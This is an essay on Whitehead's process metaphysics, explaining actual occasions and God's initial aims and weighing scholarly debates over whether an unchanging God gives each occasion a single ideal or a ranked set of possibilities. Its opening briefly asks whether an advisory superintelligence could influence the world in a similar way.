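# Whitehead's initial aims: divine influence by offering possibilities, and whether an advisory superintelligence could work the same way

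## What is an actual occasion, and why does Whitehead bring in God?

Alfred North Whitehead (1861–1947), an English mathematician who turned to metaphysics late in his career, held that the world consists of momentary events of experience, which he called actual occasions. Each occasion arises out of earlier events and also receives from God an initial aim, a first purpose for itself, which it then completes in its own way. The aim comes from God's timeless ordering of all possibilities. God therefore acts on the world by offering it possibilities. This raises the question of whether a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could work the same way, setting out and ranking options without ever giving an order.

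Whitehead's early books dealt with mathematics, logic and the philosophy of science, and he wrote *Principia Mathematica* with Bertrand Russell. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Process Theism*, he wrote about God only after moving to America in 1924. He gave his system its full form in *Process and Reality* (1929). The book is hard, and its early editions contained many hundreds of errors, with more than three hundred discrepancies between the American and English editions. David Ray Griffin and Donald Sherburne published a corrected edition in 1978, and page numbers in brackets refer to it. Readers without the book can find its passages on God and on actual occasions, in page order, in two separate indexes on Sophia University's website, both titled *Contextual Index*.

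### Occasions, and the things that last

For Whitehead, the final real things are "drops of experience, complex and interdependent" (p. 18), and there is nothing more real behind them. The lasting things most people would say the world consists of, such as atoms, stones, bodies and perhaps souls, are secondary. He calls the drops "actual entities" or "actual occasions" and uses the two names almost interchangeably, except that God counts as an actual entity, while "actual occasion" always excludes God (p. 88).

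An occasion happens and is over. It does not move, and strictly speaking it does not change, because it has no earlier and later states. Change is a difference between one occasion and the next (p. 73). A molecule crossing a room is a long route of occasions, each with a slightly different position, and its motion consists only of those differences (p. 80).

The same goes for people. Whitehead agreed with Descartes that "I am, I exist" is true each time he pronounces it, but added that a different occasion pronounces it each time (p. 75). A man's life is a "historic route" of occasions that inherit strongly from one another (p. 89). On this view, I inherit most directly from the person I was a second ago. The series is one person because each member takes over a common character from its predecessors. Whitehead calls any group of occasions held together by this kind of inheritance a society.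 A stone is also a society, and Castle Rock in Edinburgh persists from century to century because each of its moments repeats what earlier moments settled (p. 43).

The word "experience" causes most of the trouble for new readers. Whitehead treats consciousness, thought and sense-perception as late and optional additions to experience, absent from most of it (p. 36), so he did not think that stones are conscious or that electrons have thoughts. Lowe (1951), in *Whitehead’s Metaphysical System*, points out that on this view even some human experience lacks consciousness. Lowe, who had studied under Whitehead at Harvard, gives several motives for using the word, of which the most important is a dislike of dualism. Human existence, the one case we know from within, is a series of experiences. If some other things in nature had no experience at all, we could not regard them and ourselves as instances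 of a single basic kind. Lowe calls the resulting view a working hypothesis, and that seems right. It gives a unified picture of nature but requires a very thin sense of "experience", and readers who see no harm in dualism have little reason to accept it.

### How an occasion forms

One of Whitehead's examples is thirst (p. 32). A single moment in a thirsty walker's afternoon takes in the dryness of the throat, that is, occasions in the walker's body from a fraction of a second before. It also takes in the quenching of the thirst, which has not happened.

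Whitehead calls this taking-in prehension. In a prehension, an occasion makes something else part of what it becomes. The prehension is physical when the something else is another actual entity, such as a moment in the dry throat, and conceptual when it is a possibility, such as the quenching (p. 23). Every occasion has both sides, which Whitehead calls its physical pole and its mental pole. Each prehension also has a subjective form, which is how the occasion feels the thing it prehends. The walker feels the dryness with discomfort and the quenching with longing. Lowe's example is the unconscious annoyance that readers of Lowe's essay feel when they turn to a new page and see another solid mass of print.

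A positive prehension, which Whitehead also calls a feeling, brings its object into the occasion, while a negative one excludes it. In Part II of the book, *Discussions and Applications*, Whitehead says that an occasion must feel every actual entity in its past, if only vaguely, but feels only a selection of the possibilities (p. 41).

Whitehead calls these possibilities eternal objects. Lowe's examples are roundness, redness, courage and cowardice. An eternal object is a pure possibility for how something might be, and you can't learn from redness itself where or when red things will occur. Whitehead acknowledged his debt to Plato's Forms, but he didn't place his own forms in a superior world. Their only role is to be possible characters of actual things. When an eternal object comes to characterise an occasion, Whitehead calls this its "ingression" into that occasion. New occasions arise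 all the time, but there are no new eternal objects (p. 22).

The walker's moment starts with many items, such as the throat, the heat, the road and the thought of water. Whitehead calls the process that unifies them into one result concrescence, a growing-together. At the start the feelings are merely side by side. Then the dryness and the possibility of quenching it fuse into a single urge, and possibilities that have no place in this moment drop out. The quenching acts here as what Whitehead calls a lure for feeling, a possibility whose attraction draws the occasion in a certain direction. The subject comes into being through this process, rather than existing beforehand and doing the unifying. This differs from our usual view that a person exists first and then has experiences, and Lowe concedes that many philosophers find Whitehead's claim unintelligible.

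Concrescence ends in what Whitehead calls the satisfaction, which the *Contextual Index* describes as one complex feeling with nothing left undetermined (pp. 25–26). It requires only that the moment has become fully definite, with every item in its universe either taken in or shut out. It doesn't require contentment, so the satisfaction of the walker's moment may well consist in being miserably thirsty. After that the occasion's private experience is over, and it becomes one more settled fact that later occasions have to feel.

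The walker's dry throat is an efficient cause, because it belongs to the settled past and acts on the new moment. The prospect of drinking is a final cause, or aim. This aim works through the walker's present feeling of a possibility and urge to realise it, not through the future drink itself, which may never happen. Whitehead calls an occasion's purpose for itself, as it develops during concrescence, its subjective aim. The initial aim that comes from God is the first stage of this subjective aim. An occasion has final causation only while it is forming. When it finishes, it loses its aim and acquires efficient causation, which means that it acts on its successors as a settled fact (p. 29).

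### Creativity

Whitehead explains why new occasions keep coming through the notion of creativity, the principle by which many separate things become one new thing. He writes, "The many become one, and are increased by one" (p. 21). The moment of thirst gathers its past into a unity and so adds one more thing to the world, which the next moment gathers up in turn.

Creativity exists only in the particular things that exemplify it, much as dancing exists only in dancers. It is not a force or another name for God. Whitehead compares it with Aristotle's matter, which also has no character of its own, though creativity is active and matter was passive (p. 31). Whitehead's God is one of the things that exemplify creativity. He calls God its "aboriginal instance" (p. 225), meaning the instance that every other one presupposes. He also grants that in one sense God creates each temporal entity, because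 each gets its start from an initial aim, but he warns that this phrasing is misleading because it suggests that all the creativity in the universe comes from God's will.

Thomas Aquinas held that only God creates in the proper sense, because to create is to bring something out of nothing. Whitehead instead holds that every actual entity has some power to make itself. God's power is the greatest of these, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes God and creatures as co-creators. Near the end of *Process and Reality*, Whitehead writes that it is as true that the world creates God as that God creates the world (p. 348). The encyclopedia takes this less literally, and probably correctly, to mean that what creatures do affects God's experience but not whether God exists.

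### Why possibilities need God

Whitehead thinks God is needed even though occasions make themselves and creativity belongs to all of them. His reason rests on what he calls the ontological principle, which in short form is "no actual entity, then no reason" (p. 19). According to this principle, whenever something happens one way and not another, the explanation must lie in some actual entity, not in abstractions alone. That entity may be in the past of the thing that happened, or it may be the thing itself, with its own aim.

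The possibility the walker faces is fairly easy to account for, because the walker has drunk water before and past occasions can supply the idea of it. A composer about to write down a chord that nobody has ever sounded is a harder case. The chord is so far a mere possibility, yet it affects what the composer does, and by the ontological principle some actual entity must account for that effect. No past occasion has realised the chord. Perhaps an earlier occasion entertained it without realising it, but then we would have to ask where that occasion got it from. Whitehead holds that everything must be somewhere, and that "somewhere" means in some actual entity (p. 46). Since the temporal world cannot contain possibilities it has never realised, there must be an actual entity outside the temporal series that does.

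This explains where the possibilities exist, but not why any of them matters to the composer. There are endlessly many eternal objects, and nearly all of them are useless at this point in the piece: the taste of salt, the shape of a dodecahedron, most of the other chords. For a new possibility to play a part in an occasion, it must be more relevant to that occasion than the rest. Whitehead argues that this kind of relevance requires something to do the comparing, and that only actual things can compare (p. 31). (He writes "actual occasions", though by his own rule that phrase excludes God.) So the entity that holds the possibilities must also order them. From that order each occasion gets what he calls graded relevance, a ranking of possibilities by how much they matter to it. God orders them to promote intensity of experience, roughly its strength and richness. Without such an ordering,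 Whitehead says, there could be nothing new in the world and no order in it (p. 247).

Whitehead took the argument seriously enough to correct his own scheme. He had at first included a rule, the category of conceptual reversion, that would have let occasions produce novelty for themselves by feeling possibilities beyond those they took over from the past. He then asks what accounts for those further feelings, answers that it has to be an actual entity, and traces them to the occasion's feeling of God. He writes that the category of reversion is then "abolished" (p. 250).

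I doubt that the argument will move anyone who does not already accept the ontological principle.

A philosopher may hold that the chord is simply possible, and that this fact needs no location. Whitehead replies that nothing which explains anything can "float into the actual world out of nonentity" (p. 46), but this restates the principle more than it defends it. He did not claim to prove his starting points, though. He thought that a metaphysical scheme is justified by its general success in making sense of experience, and that philosophers had learned from mathematics the bad habit of looking for premises that are certain (p. 8).

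An entity that orders possibilities is also rather different from anything people worship. Whitehead knew this and did not mind. He wanted philosophers to secularise the concept of God's functions in the world, and he held that religious feeling is not an essential part of that concept (p. 207).

### From a principle to an actual entity

Whitehead developed this argument and this concept of God over time. In *A Whiteheadian Concept of God*, Wood warns against treating Whitehead's remarks from different years as equivalent. The warning matters most for 1925 to 1929, when the concept changed quickly.

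Whitehead brought God into his metaphysics almost as an afterthought. He based *Science and the Modern World* (1925) on lectures he gave in Boston that February. The theologian Cobb, in *Whitehead's Doctrine of God* (1965), finds little in the lectures to suggest that a doctrine of God was coming. In them, Whitehead even attacks thinkers who appeal to an ultimate reality to explain the order of nature but leave the appeal itself unexplained. By June, when he wrote the preface, he had added a chapter called "God".

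In that chapter, Whitehead tries to explain why the world has the particular character it has. Cobb gives the example that events occur in a four-dimensional space-time, though neither the bare notion of activity nor the realm of possibilities requires four dimensions. Something must narrow the possibilities, or no definite event could occur. Values need narrowing too, because an occasion cannot prefer one outcome to another without a prior standard of better and worse. Whitehead therefore posits a "principle of limitation", also called the principle of concretion, and names it God. He models the scheme on Spinoza's, with a single underlying activity that has three attributes: the possibilities, the actual events, and the limitation.

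This early God is the "ground for concrete actuality", not an actual thing. No one can explain why the limitation is what it is, because all explanation starts from it, so Whitehead calls God's existence "the ultimate irrationality". He identified God with the limitation rather than the underlying activity for a moral reason. If God were the source of all activity, God would be the source of all evil as well as all good. As the ground of limitation, God can divide good from evil.

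A year later, in *Religion in the Making* (1926), Whitehead makes God an actual entity. Cobb calls the change remarkable and notes that Whitehead does not explain it. God's task is still to limit, but Whitehead now explains that God does this by holding all the possibilities together in a single vision, graded by value. In 1925 he had attributed this survey of possibilities to the underlying activity, which was hard to make sense of because the activity was not an actual thing and could hardly survey anything. He now also attributes purpose, knowledge, wisdom and love to God. The world now has three "formative elements", creativity, the eternal objects and God, and Bargeliotes, in *Whitehead’s Organismic Conception of God and Its Religious Availability*, describes God as binding the other two together.

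The ontological principle of 1929 supplies the explanation that Cobb misses. If only actual entities can be reasons, then a God who is not concrete cannot be the reason for anything, and a mere principle of limitation could not limit anything. In *Process and Reality*, Whitehead kept his earlier phrase "principle of concretion" but defined it as the actual entity from which each occasion receives its initial aim (p. 244). Some of the earlier irrationality also survives, since Whitehead describes God's ordering of possibilities as a free act (p. 344) and a matter of fact (p. 31), with no deeper reason behind it.

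### The two natures of God

Whitehead uses the term "primordial nature" for God as the timeless ordering of all possibilities. It includes every eternal object and does not depend on anything that has happened in the world. God did not invent the possibilities, and they and God need each other equally (p. 257). Considered in this respect alone, God has neither fullness of feeling nor consciousness (p. 344). Whitehead calls this side of God "actually deficient" (p. 345) because even a complete survey of possibilities contains no experience of anything actual.

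The consequent nature, which is God as feeling and retaining what happens in the world, makes up the deficiency. Every finished occasion becomes a permanent part of God's experience, so this side of God is conscious and keeps growing, while the ordering of possibilities never changes. Whitehead calls this "a tender care that nothing be lost" (p. 346). The two natures are aspects of one actual entity, and they mirror the physical and mental poles of an ordinary occasion in reverse order. An occasion begins by feeling the world and goes on to possibilities, whereas God begins with the possibilities and is completed by the world.

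## How can an unchanging God give each occasion a different aim?

Whitehead's God orders all possibilities timelessly, without reference to the course of history (p. 44). Whitehead derives the initial aim from this same ordering, yet the aim has to suit one occasion in one situation, as "the best for that impasse" (p. 244). A thirsty walker who has just heard a stream behind the trees needs a different aim from the one that suited the moment before the sound. If God's ordering is the same at both moments, it is hard to see where the difference comes from.

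Cobb, in *A Whiteheadian Doctrine of God*, calls the problem perplexing. Whitehead's text supports both an unchanging God and a different aim for each occasion, sometimes on a single page. On page 105 he writes that God in the primordial nature "is unmoved by love for this particular, or that particular", and a few lines later that God's tenderness goes out to each occasion as it arises.

The order in which Whitehead wrote *Process and Reality* may explain some of this. Ford (2001), in *Why Only Two?*, argues that Whitehead worked out most of the book with a purely timeless God in mind and arrived at the consequent nature late. Wood counts only four references to the consequent nature before the last fifteen pages. So Whitehead may have traced the aim to the primordial nature before he had thought of the consequent nature, rather than choosing one over the other.

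### An ordering that covers every situation

Whitehead's own answer is clearest when the *Contextual Index* entries for pages 87, 224 and 247 are read together. According to the entry for page 87, God's ordering makes the eternal objects into lures "severally appropriate for all realizable basic conditions". This ordering is more like a rule that gives a separate ranking for each kind of situation that could arise; it can't be a single list from the best possibility to the worst. If we call the rule R and the situation s, R is fixed and an occasion in situation s receives R(s). Two occasions with different pasts get different aims from the same R, just as one tide table gives a different depth of water for each hour.

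The other two entries explain how the right part of the ordering reaches the occasion. An occasion begins with what Whitehead calls a hybrid physical feeling of God, meaning that it feels God through God's own feelings of possibilities. It takes in only those that are at least partly compatible with what it feels from the world, so its past determines which ones it receives. The walker's moment already contains the sound of the stream, so it takes in possibilities related to finding water and excludes most others. On this account, God doesn't need to know anything about the walker, because the occasion supplies all the facts of the case.

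This answers the question, since a fixed rule can give different results for different situations, but it relies on assumptions that raise difficulties.

Ford (1998), in *The Consequences of Prehending the Consequent Nature*, objects that an occasion that has no aim yet cannot pick out the right one from the many God offers. Whitehead could reply that compatibility determines the aim without the occasion choosing. But "some compatibility" rules out very little. Thirst and the sound of water are compatible with going to the stream, with sitting down to listen to it, and with despair at not being able to reach it. It isn't obvious that compatibility would single out the ranking that belongs to exactly this situation.

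Ford also objects to the size of the ordering, which would have to cover every combination of past events from which an occasion might start, including all those that never happen. Every alternative to the physical structure of our universe would have its own chemistry, biology and history, and God would have valued all of it from eternity. Ford compares such a God to "an infinitely programmed computer", a subject in name only. Ford also doubts that possibilities have any value apart from their circumstances, and asks what fairness would mean in a lifeless world and whether volcanoes are destructive on Venus. These examples are weaker than Ford thinks, because they count only against a single ranking for all situations. R can rank an eruption below the alternatives near a town and level with them on Venus.

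A better objection, drawn from Whitehead's logic, is that the timeless ordering deals only in kinds of case, however finely it divides them, and never reaches a particular one. In *Process and Reality* a proposition must be about something actual. It joins a possibility, such as being grey, to particular actual things, such as a certain stone. Ford points out that this breaks with *Principia Mathematica*, where "the present king of France is bald" was a proposition even though France had no king. So before the walker exists, there can be no proposition about the walker, only a complicated possibility of the form "thirsty creature near water, drinking".

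Oomen (1998), in *The Prehensibility of God's Consequent Nature*, accepts this and thinks it an advantage. Oomen holds that the primordial nature can supply aims by itself, but not completely specific ones, because it deals with situations only as imagined. Such an aim might favour drinking when water is near, without favouring the left-hand path over the right. Ford offers the enormous catalogue as a reconstruction of what Oomen would need to hold, and admits that it is probably not Oomen's own position.

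### A fresh proposition for each occasion

In Cobb's account, God forms a feeling about each new occasion as it arises, so that the aim fits the actual case. The object of this feeling is a proposition whose subject is the occasion and whose predicate is the form of completion that would be ideal for it in its situation. God feels this proposition with the desire that it come true. The new occasion then feels God's feeling and shares the desire to some degree, so God's ideal for the occasion becomes the occasion's ideal for itself.

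Cobb compares God with a person whose general aim at a satisfying life stays the same while its form alters with every change of circumstances. People also act in the present so as to influence later occasions. Someone decides to raise a hand and the body nearly always obeys, or resolves not to forget an appointment and has rather less success. God's constant aim is at beauty, which in its unchanging form is indifferent to how anyone achieves it. Only the particular aims vary. But God can form them only by taking account of what has actually happened, and that knowledge belongs to the consequent nature. (Cobb adds that past creatures also contribute aims, though God's counts for most.)

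Cobb argues more generally that Whitehead too often writes as if God's two natures were separate agents with separate jobs. In any other actual entity, the whole entity acts, and Cobb sees no reason to make God an exception.

Many interpreters join the natures in a similar way. Oomen, who disagrees, calls this the standard opinion and lists William Christian (*An Interpretation of Whitehead's Metaphysics*, 1959) and Lewis Ford among those who hold it. In Ford's 1973 version, God's decision about possibilities lies outside time, but it takes effect in time as God matches each new state of the world with the grading of possibilities that suits it best. Ford was answering Delwin Brown's complaint, in *Freedom and Faithfulness In Whitehead's God*, that a God who orders all possibilities once and for all is free only once and afterward runs like a programmed computer. Ford replied that there is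 no "afterward", because God did not make the decision at some early date, and so no past event has fixed everything since.

Cobb's proposition, however, breaks Whitehead's rule that a proposition must be about something actual, because the new occasion is not yet actual. Ford sees this and makes the proposition about the finished occasions in the new one's past. For the walker, it would be about the dry throat, the road and the sound of the stream, and its predicate would be a way for them to come together. A proposition about exactly these past occasions can also belong to only one new occasion, since Whitehead holds that no two occasions have exactly the same past (p. 65).

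Felt (1974), in *The Temporality of Divine Freedom*, argues that the content of the fresh proposition can only repeat the timeless valuation. If the primordial nature is already the best possible adjustment of possibilities, God has no reason to rank them differently when the case arrives. In the terms used above, God learns what s is and applies an unchanged R to it. The consequent nature therefore contributes knowledge of the situation but no new judgement of value.

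Felt, a Jesuit, thinks this leaves out something that matters to religion. Whitehead wrote that a person who enjoys an apple tart enjoys a sort of taste. Felt replies that the person enjoys the tart, and that in the same way God loves individuals and not just their characteristics. Felt therefore proposes that God feels each proposition with an intensity that neither the timeless ordering nor the state of the world determines, and that this intensity is the main thing that makes an aim attractive. This would let God respond freely to individuals without changing that ordering. But Whitehead's writings support the proposal only indirectly, and Felt relies at least as much on the prophet Hosea.

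### One entity or a series?

Bringing in the consequent nature creates a problem, because an occasion can be felt by others only once it has finished, and God's consequent nature never finishes. Whitehead describes God as "always in concrescence and never in the past" (p. 31). If aims depend on the consequent nature, every occasion must begin by feeling something that, by the ordinary rule, cannot be felt. The philosopher A. H. Johnson raised this difficulty with Whitehead, and Oomen quotes the reply: "This is a genuine problem. I have not attempted to solve it."

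Charles Hartshorne, and Cobb for much of his career, solved this problem by treating God as a series of occasions, as Whitehead treats a human life. Creatures could then feel each divine moment as soon as it was over. Cobb argues that Whitehead's own statements require this view. Whitehead says that God's experience of the world affects the world, but what happens inside an occasion has no effect on others until the occasion is complete. Whitehead also speaks of God's satisfaction, which a single, unending entity would never reach. Cobb accepts that the divine occasions would have to follow one another very quickly. God must deal separately with every electronic event, so each second must contain at least as many divine occasions as electronic ones.

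Whitehead considered the idea that God is a series of occasions, but told Johnson he rejected it because the past is lost in a series, whereas God loses nothing. Brown, who favours the series view, calls this the argument from temporal loss. Cobb replies that we lose our past because we remember only fragments of it. He argues that a divine moment that retained the whole of the previous one would lose nothing of value, even though the previous moment would be over.

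Oomen raises two further objections. The first is that each divine occasion would be unfinished for an instant, during which no creature could feel God. This seems weak, since creatures could still feel the last finished divine occasion. The second, more serious objection is that a member of a series starts by feeling what came before it, and so needs an aim suited to its situation. Ordinary occasions get this aim from God, but there is no further God to give one to a divine occasion. Cobb can say that every divine occasion repeats the same survey of possibilities, and that we may count the repetitions as one act, as we do with a minute's gaze at a painting. God would then keep renewing the ordering of possibilities, which differs from Whitehead's single timeless decision.

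Treating God as a series of occasions explains only how anything can feel God. Felt notes that if each divine occasion renews the same ordering, this still doesn't explain how God gives particular aims.

Those who keep Whitehead's view of God as a single entity have to explain how God can be unfinished and still be felt by other entities. Oomen distinguishes being definite from being complete. The past is fully definite at every moment, yet it keeps growing, and God's satisfaction could grow in the same way. In Oomen's greatly simplified account, God aims to keep all past occasions and integrate them. God could achieve this at every moment and still have more to do at the next. Oomen also denies that God must perish to be felt. Whitehead says that if an entity perishes, it becomes available to others, but it doesn't follow that an entity that never perishes never becomes available.

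The logic is sound, but Ford objects that the past is also definite and incomplete, and nobody supposes that the past is having experiences. If God is definite at every moment, he argues, then God has become an object and is no longer a subject. Voskuil (1999), in *Discussion of Palmyre M.F. Oomen’s Recent Essays in Process Studies*, objects instead that Oomen treats what a series of concrete moments have in common as something concrete.

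Marjorie Suchocki answers that God begins with possibilities. Because God's survey of them is already complete, God starts out satisfied, and creatures feel this first satisfaction rather than the consequent nature. The consequent nature takes in the world so that the unchanging satisfaction can bear on each situation differently. Suchocki's God must therefore know the whole of the particular case, though the occasion receives from that knowledge only an ordering fitted to it. Oomen objects that this conflicts with the last page of *Process and Reality*, where God's completed experience "passes back into the temporal world" (p. 351).

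David Conner objected that Suchocki wants a God who is both outside time and in it, because taking in one event after another is already a temporal process. Edwards (2013), in *God as a Single Processing Actual Entity*, defends Suchocki. For Whitehead, time is the passage from one occasion to another, which requires the first to perish. God takes in events one after another, but nothing in God perishes, so God has succession without time. Edwards adds that satisfaction ordinarily means being both definite and finished, but that God's satisfaction is only definite. This is close to Oomen's solution.

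It also depends heavily on how "temporal" is defined. Edwards grants that before Jacob was born, God's dealings with Jacob were in some sense still future for God. Most people would call a being with a future temporal, and Edwards asks them to give up that ordinary usage.

Ford eventually concluded from the failure of these attempts that perhaps no creature can feel an unfinished God. God would then be pure subject and would influence the world without being felt, for instance as a general creativity that arrives in each occasion with a vague aim, which the occasion makes definite. This keeps God responsive but gives up Whitehead's account of how the aim arrives.

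### The falling piano

Sherburne (1986), in *Decentering Whitehead*, illustrates the practical side of the dispute with an invented accident. A grand piano slides off the top of the Empire State Building while a woman is looking in shop windows below. God can't make the piano swerve, because the occasions in a piano have almost no capacity to do anything new. But the woman could step back without breaking any law of nature, and God, who feels every finished event, knows that the piano is falling.

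Sherburne argues that if initial aims pass on what God knows, people in her position and captains steering towards icebergs would regularly get warnings, but newspaper reports show that they don't. If aims instead supply only possibilities and some sense of their value, he argues, God has nothing to add for a seasoned New Yorker, who already knows from experience what can go wrong on a pavement. Whitehead would answer that no past experience could supply the composer's new chord. Sherburne replies that people who argue about who wrote Shakespeare's plays all assume that the author needed a good education and some knowledge of the world, and none of them thinks that the plays required God.

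Ford's partial reply is that we become conscious of an aim only if we also perceive what it concerns, so an aim that directed a driver to an empty parking space would not make the driver aware of the space. This explains why the woman gets no message, but a God who knew about the piano could save her without one by making a hat in the window suddenly attractive to her. Sherburne's accidents count against that kind of guidance too, unless its pull is usually very weak.

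For Oomen, this is a reason to keep the consequent nature out of the initial aim. If God chose aims using detailed knowledge that the woman lacked, God would be to blame when no warning came. God would not be to blame if the aims came only from the timeless ordering, because the piano would then have no effect on them.

Cobb later moved towards this position. In Process and Faith's *Divine Providence* (2014), Cobb says that the primordial nature gives every occasion its aim and that the consequent nature plays a part only in some. As an example, Cobb describes planning a career in the government foreign service, then stopping abruptly on the way to church one Sunday and knowing that the career would be in the church. It felt "more like being informed than being asked". Cobb admits that this may be self-deception. If it was not, Sherburne's question applies again in a narrower form, since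 a God who can inform a student about a career could presumably also warn a captain about an iceberg.

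## Is the initial aim one possibility or a ranked set?

Suppose someone opens an unfair letter from an old friend and has four replies in mind: suggesting that they meet, writing back with a frank explanation, saying nothing, or sending an angry answer. A real decision would run through many occasions, but we can safely treat it as one. If God's timeless ordering includes a ranking for this situation, the occasion might receive the whole ranking of the four replies. Or it might receive only an ideal and have to find the other replies itself.

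Ford described these two options in a debate about freedom. Neville (1970) objected in *The Impossibility of Whitehead's God in Christian Theology* that God's contribution to each occasion restricts what the occasion can choose, and he printed Ford's replies in the same paper. In one reply, Ford says the initial aim may be "a graded set of alternatives" that covers everything open to the occasion, or a single aim so rich and indefinite that every possible outcome is either a reduced version or a more definite form of it. Ford thought the occasion could keep its freedom either way, and did not choose between the two.

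### The two readings in modern notation

In modern notation, which Whitehead did not use, let S be the set of outcomes that the occasion's past allows. Each outcome is a complete way for the moment to turn out. In the example, S has four members, and concrescence has to end in exactly one of them.

On the ranked reading, God gives the occasion an order on all of S, so that for any two outcomes, God prefers one to the other or values them equally. On the single-aim reading, God gives the occasion a region A of S, containing the outcomes that fully realise the aim. The aim is completely specific if A has only one member, and it gives no guidance if A is the whole of S.

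In the letter example, the ranked reading might put meeting first, the explanation second, silence third and the angry answer last. On the single-aim reading, the aim might be to be honest with the friend and keep the friendship. Meeting and explaining are definite ways of doing that, so both belong to A. The other two are reduced versions of the aim, because silence may keep the friendship but isn't honest, and the angry answer is honest but may end the friendship.

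The single aim therefore implies a partial ranking. It puts meeting and explaining above the other two replies, and it would put a reply that was both dishonest and hostile below all four. But it doesn't settle whether meeting is better than explaining. Nor does it settle whether silence is better than anger, because those two replies leave out different parts of the aim. On the ranked reading, God has an answer to both questions. So the two readings differ mainly in how many of the comparisons God supplies.

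On either reading, one part of the aim can't be a set of alternatives. Cobb points out that the initial aim fixes the region of space and time that an occasion will occupy, and so which earlier occasions make up its past. S depends on that past, so there is no S until God has settled the region. The occasion can't choose its own standpoint, because it would already need one to make the choice.

### What Whitehead wrote

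Readers most often set two phrases against each other, both from the same paragraph (p. 244). Whitehead calls the initial aim "the best for that impasse", which suggests one possibility, although a ranked set also has a best member. A few lines later he writes that the aim "determines the initial gradations of relevance" of eternal objects, which suggests a ranked set. But the aim could still be a single ideal that determines the ranking, much as choosing a destination makes some roads more useful than others.

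The ranked reading faces a further difficulty. Whitehead speaks here of grading eternal objects, and an eternal object is a character such as warmth or frankness, not a complete reply to a letter. Grading these characters does not by itself rank the replies that combine them.

Other passages in the *Contextual Index* support an ordering of this limited kind. God's complete valuation of eternal objects (p. 31) gives them their graded relevance, but the valuation is God's, so it doesn't follow that each occasion receives all of it. On p. 164 Whitehead extends this relevance to "each stage of concrescence", so the ordering still matters after the occasion receives its aim.

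He comes closest to joining the two ideas on p. 207, where he says that every creature feels the "graduated order of appetitions" in God, which makes it possible to sense that some definite outcome suits a given situation. This fits a ranking with a clear first place quite well, but it would also fit a single ideal whose position comes from a ranking that only God possesses in full.

The best evidence that the initial aim includes several possibilities is on p. 224. Whitehead writes that the occasion's basic feeling of its aim "starts with conditioned alternatives" and that successive decisions reduce it to coherence, a change he calls a simplification. It is hard to see how an aim at one completely specific outcome could start with alternatives or need simplifying, so the passage is strong evidence against region A having just one member.

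It counts much less against Ford's rich and indefinite aim. "Be honest and keep the friendship" already contains alternatives, since the letter's reader could do it in person or on paper. Whitehead also doesn't say in this passage that the alternatives are ranked. Further down the page, he says the aim comes with "indeterminations awaiting its own decisions". This fits both readings, since what is left open could be the details of one aim or the choice among several outcomes. He then adds that the new creature cannot make these decisions before the novelties that arise during its concrescence. That is a little awkward for the view that the occasion starts with a finished list, because if everything relevant were already on the list, it isn't clear why the creature would have to wait to decide.

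A passage on p. 278 also suggests that some alternatives come in late. Whitehead says that in the higher organisms "the more remote alternative possibilities" can become effective, and he attributes feelings of them to conceptual reversion, the rule he abolished in favour of feelings derived from God. So a late alternative also comes from God's ordering, even if it was not part of the initial aim.

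### Why an occasion might need one aim, or several

The order in which Whitehead wrote the book might seem to favour a single aim. Ford (1992), in *Subjectivity in the Making*, reconstructs an early version of the theory in which a new occasion selected its ideal of itself from an "objective lure". This was a stock of possibilities that past occasions had sorted for it, including some they had rejected. The selection looks much like choosing from a set of options, except that past occasions, rather than God, did most of the sorting.

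Selecting requires a subject, but in Whitehead's later theory the subject doesn't exist yet. Something else had to hold the many feelings together from the start, and on Ford's account Whitehead introduced the subjective aim to do this. The aim is a single feeling that lasts through the whole concrescence and steers the others. Because it has to unify what the past supplies, Whitehead had to derive it from God.

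Page 224 belongs to the later theory, and there the aim starts with alternatives. Whitehead therefore seems to have moved the alternatives inside the aim, rather than replaced many possibilities with one, as this history might suggest. The history does rule out a version of the ranked reading in which a small self first comes into being and then chooses from God's list. If there is a ranking, the occasion has to feel it as a difference in how strongly the possibilities attract.

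Ford gives arguments that support both readings. In *An Appraisal of Whiteheadian Nontheism*, Ford (1977) says that creativity drives many feelings to converge but gives them no focus, so the process needs an ideal possibility to aim at. This seems to favour a single aim. But a ranking with a clear first place would also provide a focus, and a sharper one than a single aim that several outcomes would satisfy equally.

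In the 1992 article, Ford argues that if an occasion really decides, there must be alternatives, and if its decision isn't random, the alternatives must differ in value for it. Someone who felt no difference between the four replies could only pick one blindly. This shows that the occasion needs some ranking, but not that God supplies it, because the occasion could form its own preferences as it goes along. In *Whitehead Word Book* (2008), Cobb says that occasions can "value up" and "value down" parts of what they inherit, which would be one way to form such preferences.

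### One ideal with others around it

Cobb noticed in 1965 that "the best" and "indeterminations" seem to conflict. If the aim is at the best possibility, it seems to be quite specific already, and any later change would be for the worse. If the aim is indefinite, it is hard to see how it can be directed at an ideal. Cobb's solution is that one possibility is ideal in the situation, and closely related ones depart from it but are still appropriate. The aim includes this whole set, and the occasion's final form comes from within it. The set's limits preserve a minimum of order in the world, but they are loose enough for occasions to damage higher kinds of order by choosing a worse possibility.

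Cobb's reading is a version of the ranked reading with a definite first place. It explains better than Ford's single aim why "best" and "gradations" occur in the same paragraph. Its weak point is the step from graded eternal objects to a graded set of complete outcomes, which Whitehead never clearly takes. Cobb also leaves open whether the lesser possibilities are fully ordered among themselves. If they are, it matters whether they are ordered by relevance or by goodness, since an angry answer may be extremely relevant to someone who has just read an insult without being at all good.

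In Cobb's account, God feels a proposition about the ideal for each occasion, which seems to make the initial aim a single possibility. The proposition's predicate could be narrow ("suggests a meeting") or broad ("is honest and keeps the friendship"), so the aim could be more or less specific. But one proposition about the ideal contains no information about the second-best reply. To pass on a ranking as well, God would need to feel several propositions about the same occasion and desire some of them more than others. Cobb doesn't say this, though the account could probably include it easily.

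Some of the disagreement may come from the word "aim". Cobb observes that an artist's "aim" can mean a type of beauty, the painting that would have it, or the artist's act of striving for it. Whitehead uses the word in all three ways. A single act of striving can involve several possibilities, so two readers could agree about what happens in an occasion and still disagree about whether its aim is one or many.

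In *The Viability of Whitehead's God for Christian Theology*, Ford (1970) similarly says that God provides the best possibility for unifying what the occasion inherits. This persuades without coercing, because one possibility doesn't exclude others and the alternatives are "equally capable of realization". Ford must mean that the occasion could equally well realise them, not that they are equally good. Ford doesn't say whether God provides these alternatives along with the best possibility.

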